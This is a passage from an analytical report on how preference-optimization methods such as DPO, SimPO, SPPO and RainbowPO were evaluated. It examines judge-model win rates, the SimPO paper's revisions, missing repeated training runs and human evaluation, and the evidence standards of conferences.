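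Data explains other differences. In the SimPO paper, better labels raised DPO's LC win rate by more than SimPO's lead over DPO, which fits the order of importance in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. The evidence on scale is thinner. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that pairwise methods outperformed pointwise ones on chat at 7 and 8 billion parameters, but on math only at 14 billion. The reversal Li reported between SimPO and DPO depends too heavily on answer format to add much to this evidence.

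SimPO's lead of about 5 points in LC win rate survived *RainbowPO*'s tuning of DPO. Judges liked the two models' answers about equally, but SimPO's were 19% shorter, so its advantage is getting the same approval with less text. That is useful, but it's a narrower claim than better alignment. Adding only length normalization to DPO had a similar effect. RainbowPO's own method beat the tuned DPO by 8.0 points in LC win rate and 4.0 in raw win rate, the largest remaining gain in these comparisons. However, *RainbowPO* chose the method's components and at least some of its settings using the same benchmark it reports, so the result needs independent replication.

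None of these four recent studies measured win rates over several training runs of each method. If win rates varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as assumed earlier, five runs each of DPO and one variant would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. This estimate ignores the benchmark's own sampling error. Many groups that publish new variants could run such an experiment.

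## What peer reviewers accepted as sufficient evidence

Leading machine-learning conferences have accepted papers on new methods without several training runs of each method, even though those runs would be affordable. NeurIPS published DPO in 2023 and SimPO in 2024, and ICLR published SPPO and RainbowPO in 2025. The European Open Source AI Index lists Zephyr as a 2024 paper at COLM, a newer conference on language models.

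At these conferences, several reviewers read each submission, the authors reply, and a more senior reviewer recommends a decision. Much of this exchange is on the public website OpenReview, where readers could see what evidence reviewers asked for. The reviews of these papers were not available for this comparison, so it is based on the published papers and does not attribute requests or opinions to any reviewer.

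### How the SimPO paper changed

Meng and colleagues posted three versions of the SimPO paper, on May 23, July 8 and November 1, 2024. The third is marked as a NeurIPS 2024 paper.

| | First version | Third version |
|---|---|---|
| Competing methods | 5 | 8, with RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO added |
| Training settings | 4 | the same 4, plus Llama 3 with better labels and Gemma 2 |
| KL divergence from the reference model | not measured | measured on held-out preferred answers |
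| DPO with SimPO's components | not tested | tested in two settings |
| Tests with answer keys | 6 | the same 6, plus GSM8K and MMLU without worked examples |
| Error figures for the win rates | yes | yes |
| Votes by people | none | Chatbot Arena rank of one model |
| Repeated training runs | none | none |

The first version's appendix already contained the error figures and the losses on GSM8K, so they were not added in response to anything that happened after the paper appeared.

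Meng and colleagues say they added two of the tests in July because other researchers had asked whether length normalization and the target margin would also help DPO. The first version included neither test. Length normalization gave the mixed results described earlier. Adding only the margin left DPO's LC win rate almost unchanged in Mistral-Base (15.2%, compared with 15.1%) and lowered it from 26.8% to 23.0% in Mistral-Instruct.

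In the July experiments with better labels, Meng and colleagues also changed SimPO's settings, raising β from 2.5 to 10 and γ from 1.4 to 3. Both new values are well above the highest ones in their original search, which were 2.5 for β and 1.6 for γ. SimPO's 9-point gain in LC win rate therefore combines the effects of the new labels and the new settings. The appendix gives new settings only for SimPO.

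In the September appendix, the team explained why it submitted its Gemma model to Chatbot Arena. It had "relied solely on automated metrics" during development and wanted to know whether those metrics matched real users' preferences. The model's rise of 11 places suggests that they did, but the team chose the model by automated scores and consulted people only afterward.

The abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings ends with the Gemma model's win rates and its Chatbot Arena rank. Those results come from an appendix dated September 16, nearly four months after the first version. A reader of the proceedings can't tell whether the reviewers judged these results, and the same uncertainty applies to any paper revised before publication.

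The main table and the appendix give different Arena-Hard scores for Llama-3-Base, as they do for the LC win rates noted earlier. CPO has 5.8% in one and 11.6% in the other, and SLiC-HF has 6.0% and 10.3%. SimPO's 23.4% is far above all of them, so the mistake does not affect the paper's conclusion, but it shows that a paper can be accepted with incorrect scores.

SimPO's two headline gains over DPO are based on the same scores in both versions of the paper. The extra experiments gave readers more reasons to be cautious about those gains, but the abstract still leads with them.

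### Eight accepted papers

The table below covers eight accepted papers that introduced or popularized a preference-optimization method or recipe. They were selected for this report because they are prominent in the earlier sections and span 2023 to 2026. The sample is not random, and adding Ai2's Tülu reports, for example, would make the evidence look broader. "Unclear" marks unverified points.

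| Paper and venue | Chat benchmarks | Human evaluation | Other benchmarks | Standard errors | Several training seeds | Safety or honesty tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, NeurIPS 2023 | none of the three; GPT-4 win rates on summaries and dialogue | yes, on summaries | film-review sentiment | unclear | no | none |
| Zephyr, COLM 2024 | MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 1 | no | four multiple-choice tests | yes, for AlpacaEval | no | TruthfulQA |
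| KTO, ICML 2024 | AlpacaEval 2; GPT-4 win rates against SFT answers | yes, on chat | tests with answer keys | significance tests | unclear | harmlessness, as one of the judge's criteria |
| ORPO, EMNLP 2024 | AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench | no | reward-model win rates; IFEval in the first version | yes, for AlpacaEval | unclear | none |
| SimPO, NeurIPS 2024 | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena votes on one model | six tests with answer keys | yes | no | TruthfulQA |
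| SPPO, ICLR 2025 | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench | unclear | Open LLM Leaderboard | unclear | unclear | TruthfulQA |
| RainbowPO, ICLR 2025 | AlpacaEval 2 | no | none | unclear | no | none |
| IRPO, Findings of EACL 2026 | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard | unclear | GSM8K | unclear | unclear | unclear |

(The Open LLM Leaderboard is Hugging Face's collection of tests with answer keys. ICML is another major machine-learning conference, and EMNLP and EACL are conferences on language processing. "Findings" is a companion volume for accepted papers outside the main program.)

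All eight papers use a language model as judge, and seven use some version of AlpacaEval. RainbowPO is the only one with no other kind of test, so these conferences usually accepted papers with other evidence too. Feuer and colleagues give a less favorable picture, but their count left out appendices. Both descriptions can be true, because authors often put win rates in the abstract and math scores in the appendix.

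Only the DPO and KTO papers are known to have used human judges to compare training methods, and both are among the earliest in the sample. SimPO's Chatbot Arena votes did not include a DPO version of the same model, so the claim that SimPO beats DPO still depends on judge models.

The column on training seeds has no clear "yes", so none of the reported standard errors is known to cover variation between training runs.

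The evidence on safety and honesty is also thin. Three of the eight papers report a TruthfulQA score, but all three trained on UltraFeedback's prompts, which makes those scores suspect. None is known to test separately whether the trained model refuses harmful requests. Some of the papers open with a broad sense of alignment, but their publication does not mean that anyone tested for it. The SimPO paper begins with the goal of "helpful, honest, and harmless" models, and Wu and colleagues motivate SPPO with tasks that require reliability, safety and ethical alignment. Tunstall and colleagues wrote more specifically of "intent alignment" for Zephyr, but they too relied on chat scores.

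### What the conferences ask for

NeurIPS requires authors to state in a checklist whether they report error bars or other information about statistical significance for the experiments behind their main claims. It also asks them to state which source of variation the error bars capture, and whether these are standard deviations or standard errors. Authors may answer no if they give a reason, such as the amount of computation needed.

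Under this rule, an author can answer yes by reporting the sampling error over AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, without reporting variation between training runs. The rule does not require human evaluation or any particular benchmark.

The SimPO paper's appendix lists a "standard deviation" of 1.4 points for SimPO's raw win rate of 34.8% on Mistral-Instruct. At that win rate, a single yes-or-no vote would have a standard deviation of about 48 points, and the standard error over 805 prompts would be about 1.7. The listed figure must therefore be a standard error, somewhat reduced by AlpacaEval's probability-weighted votes. Meng and colleagues remark that the figures show no significant outliers or instability, but with one training run per method, the figures could not have revealed instability in training.

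ICLR tells its reviewers that falling short of the state of the art is not by itself a reason to reject a paper. Under this guidance, a method did not need the highest win rate in its table to be accepted. Reviewers may have applied a stricter standard in practice, or authors may have expected them to.

ICLR 2025 accepted method papers such as SPPO and RainbowPO, but it also accepted the papers on SOS-Bench and on the fixed reply that earned top scores, which exposed problems with the method papers' evidence. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2025) examined a related problem in the training data. Random fluctuations in a preference dataset can make poor answers look good or decent answers look bad, and a model trained on the data can learn these errors.

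ICLR 2025 could accept both kinds of paper without contradiction. It handled more than 11,000 submissions, with about four reviews each, so separate groups of reviewers judged separate claims. SPPO's results also came out months before the SOS-Bench preprint appeared in September 2024, so its experiments could not have been designed around SOS-Bench's findings.

Papers written after the criticism are a better test of whether standards changed. IRPO, from 2026, is only one case, but it responds to known biases in win rates by reporting Arena-Hard win rates corrected for length and style, which the SimPO paper lacked, and by adding a math test. Its main results are still win rates.

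### Why win rates may have been enough

Cost is the most obvious explanation for the use of automatic rather than human evaluation. Human evaluation cost $242 per model in AlpacaFarm in 2023. At that price, evaluating all 40 models in SimPO's main table would have cost about $9,700, which few academic groups would spend on one table. Evaluating them with AlpacaEval would cost less than $400.

But researchers could limit human evaluation to the comparison that matters most. At the same price, having people choose between SimPO's and DPO's answers to 805 prompts in each of the four settings would have cost about $970. Each comparison would have had a standard error of about 1.8 points, as precise as a yes-or-no win rate from AlpacaEval. Some prompts need expert raters, who would charge more, and recruiting people takes time. Even so, while cost is a good reason not to have people judge every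 model, it is a much weaker reason to skip human evaluation entirely.

Limited compute is an even weaker reason for omitting repeated training. At the training times reported in the IRPO paper, five runs each of DPO and SimPO would take 17.5 hours, less than the 27 hours spent trying 18 configurations of SimPO. Researchers who can try that many configurations once can usually train the best one several times.

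Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2025) say in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* that evaluating preference-optimization methods on language models is prohibitively expensive and noisy, and that model size and hyperparameters also affect the results. They instead compare methods on MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which programs learn to move simulated bodies. These experiments are cheaper and easier to control, much like DPO's experiment with film reviews. They can't show which answers people will prefer from a chat model, but NeurIPS 2025 accepted the paper, so researchers can publish in this field with other kinds of evidence.

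Comparability with earlier papers is another plausible reason for using the same benchmarks. Meng and colleagues described their three chat benchmarks as widely adopted and encouraged others to reuse their settings "for better and fairer comparisons". Once several papers report the same benchmarks, leaving one out makes a new method harder to compare with earlier ones and may look like hiding a bad result. However, scores for the same model vary between papers, so researchers still have to rerun the baselines themselves.

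Reviewers may also have asked for the same benchmarks, which would give authors a strong incentive to include them from the start. The SimPO paper's revision history shows no sign of such requests, since none of its dated additions introduces a new judge-scored benchmark. But this is only one paper, and its first version already included all three. Finding out how common such requests are would require reading the reviews.

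Reviewers may also have judged some papers mainly on their theory. DPO's derivation would have been a contribution even with modest experiments. SPPO is similar, because much of the paper is about game theory.

Wu and colleagues treat training as a game between two models that answer the same prompts. A preference model gives the probability that one answer beats another. The goal is a model that no opponent can beat more than half the time on average. This goal makes sense even if preferences are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no single reward score can represent.

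In each round, the ideal update multiplies an answer's probability by exp(ηP), where P is now its chance of beating the current model and η controls the size of the step, and then rescales so that all the probabilities add up to one. The practical version trains on the loss

L = average of ( log[π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] − η(P − 1/2) )²

where π_t is the current model and π the one in training. With η = 1, an answer that wins 80% of the time has a target of 0.3, so its probability should rise by a factor of e^0.3, or about 1.35. An answer that wins 30% of the time has a target of −0.2, so its probability should fall by about 18%. An answer that wins half the time should stay where it is.

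Wu and colleagues prove that a mixture of the models from T rounds of training approaches the goal of the game. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The proof assumes that every round finds the exact optimum of the ideal update.

The experiments differ from these conditions in that they run for three rounds, test individual models instead of the mixture, estimate P from five answers per prompt, and replace the rescaling factor with a constant. The preferences come from PairRM, a model with 0.4 billion parameters, so even a perfect solution of the game would be guaranteed unbeatable only when PairRM is the judge, not when GPT-4 Turbo or a person is. A reviewer who valued the theorem could reasonably have treated the win rates as a check that the practical version works at all, which requires much less precision than a claim to beat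 DPO by a few points.

A sample of accepted papers cannot show which of these explanations is right, or even whether stronger evidence improves a paper's chances. Suppose 100 papers on new methods are submitted and 30 are accepted, 24 of them without human evaluation. If 56 of the 70 rejected papers also have no human evaluation, the acceptance rate is 30% for papers with it and for papers without it. If 66 of the rejected papers have none, the rate is 60% for papers with human evaluation and 27% for those without. The accepted papers are the same in both cases. ICLR also publishes its reviews of rejected submissions, so researchers could count how often papers with and without human evaluation, repeated training or safety tests were accepted. They would still have to allow for differences in the quality of the ideas and the writing, because a team that can afford a human study may also have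 written a better paper.
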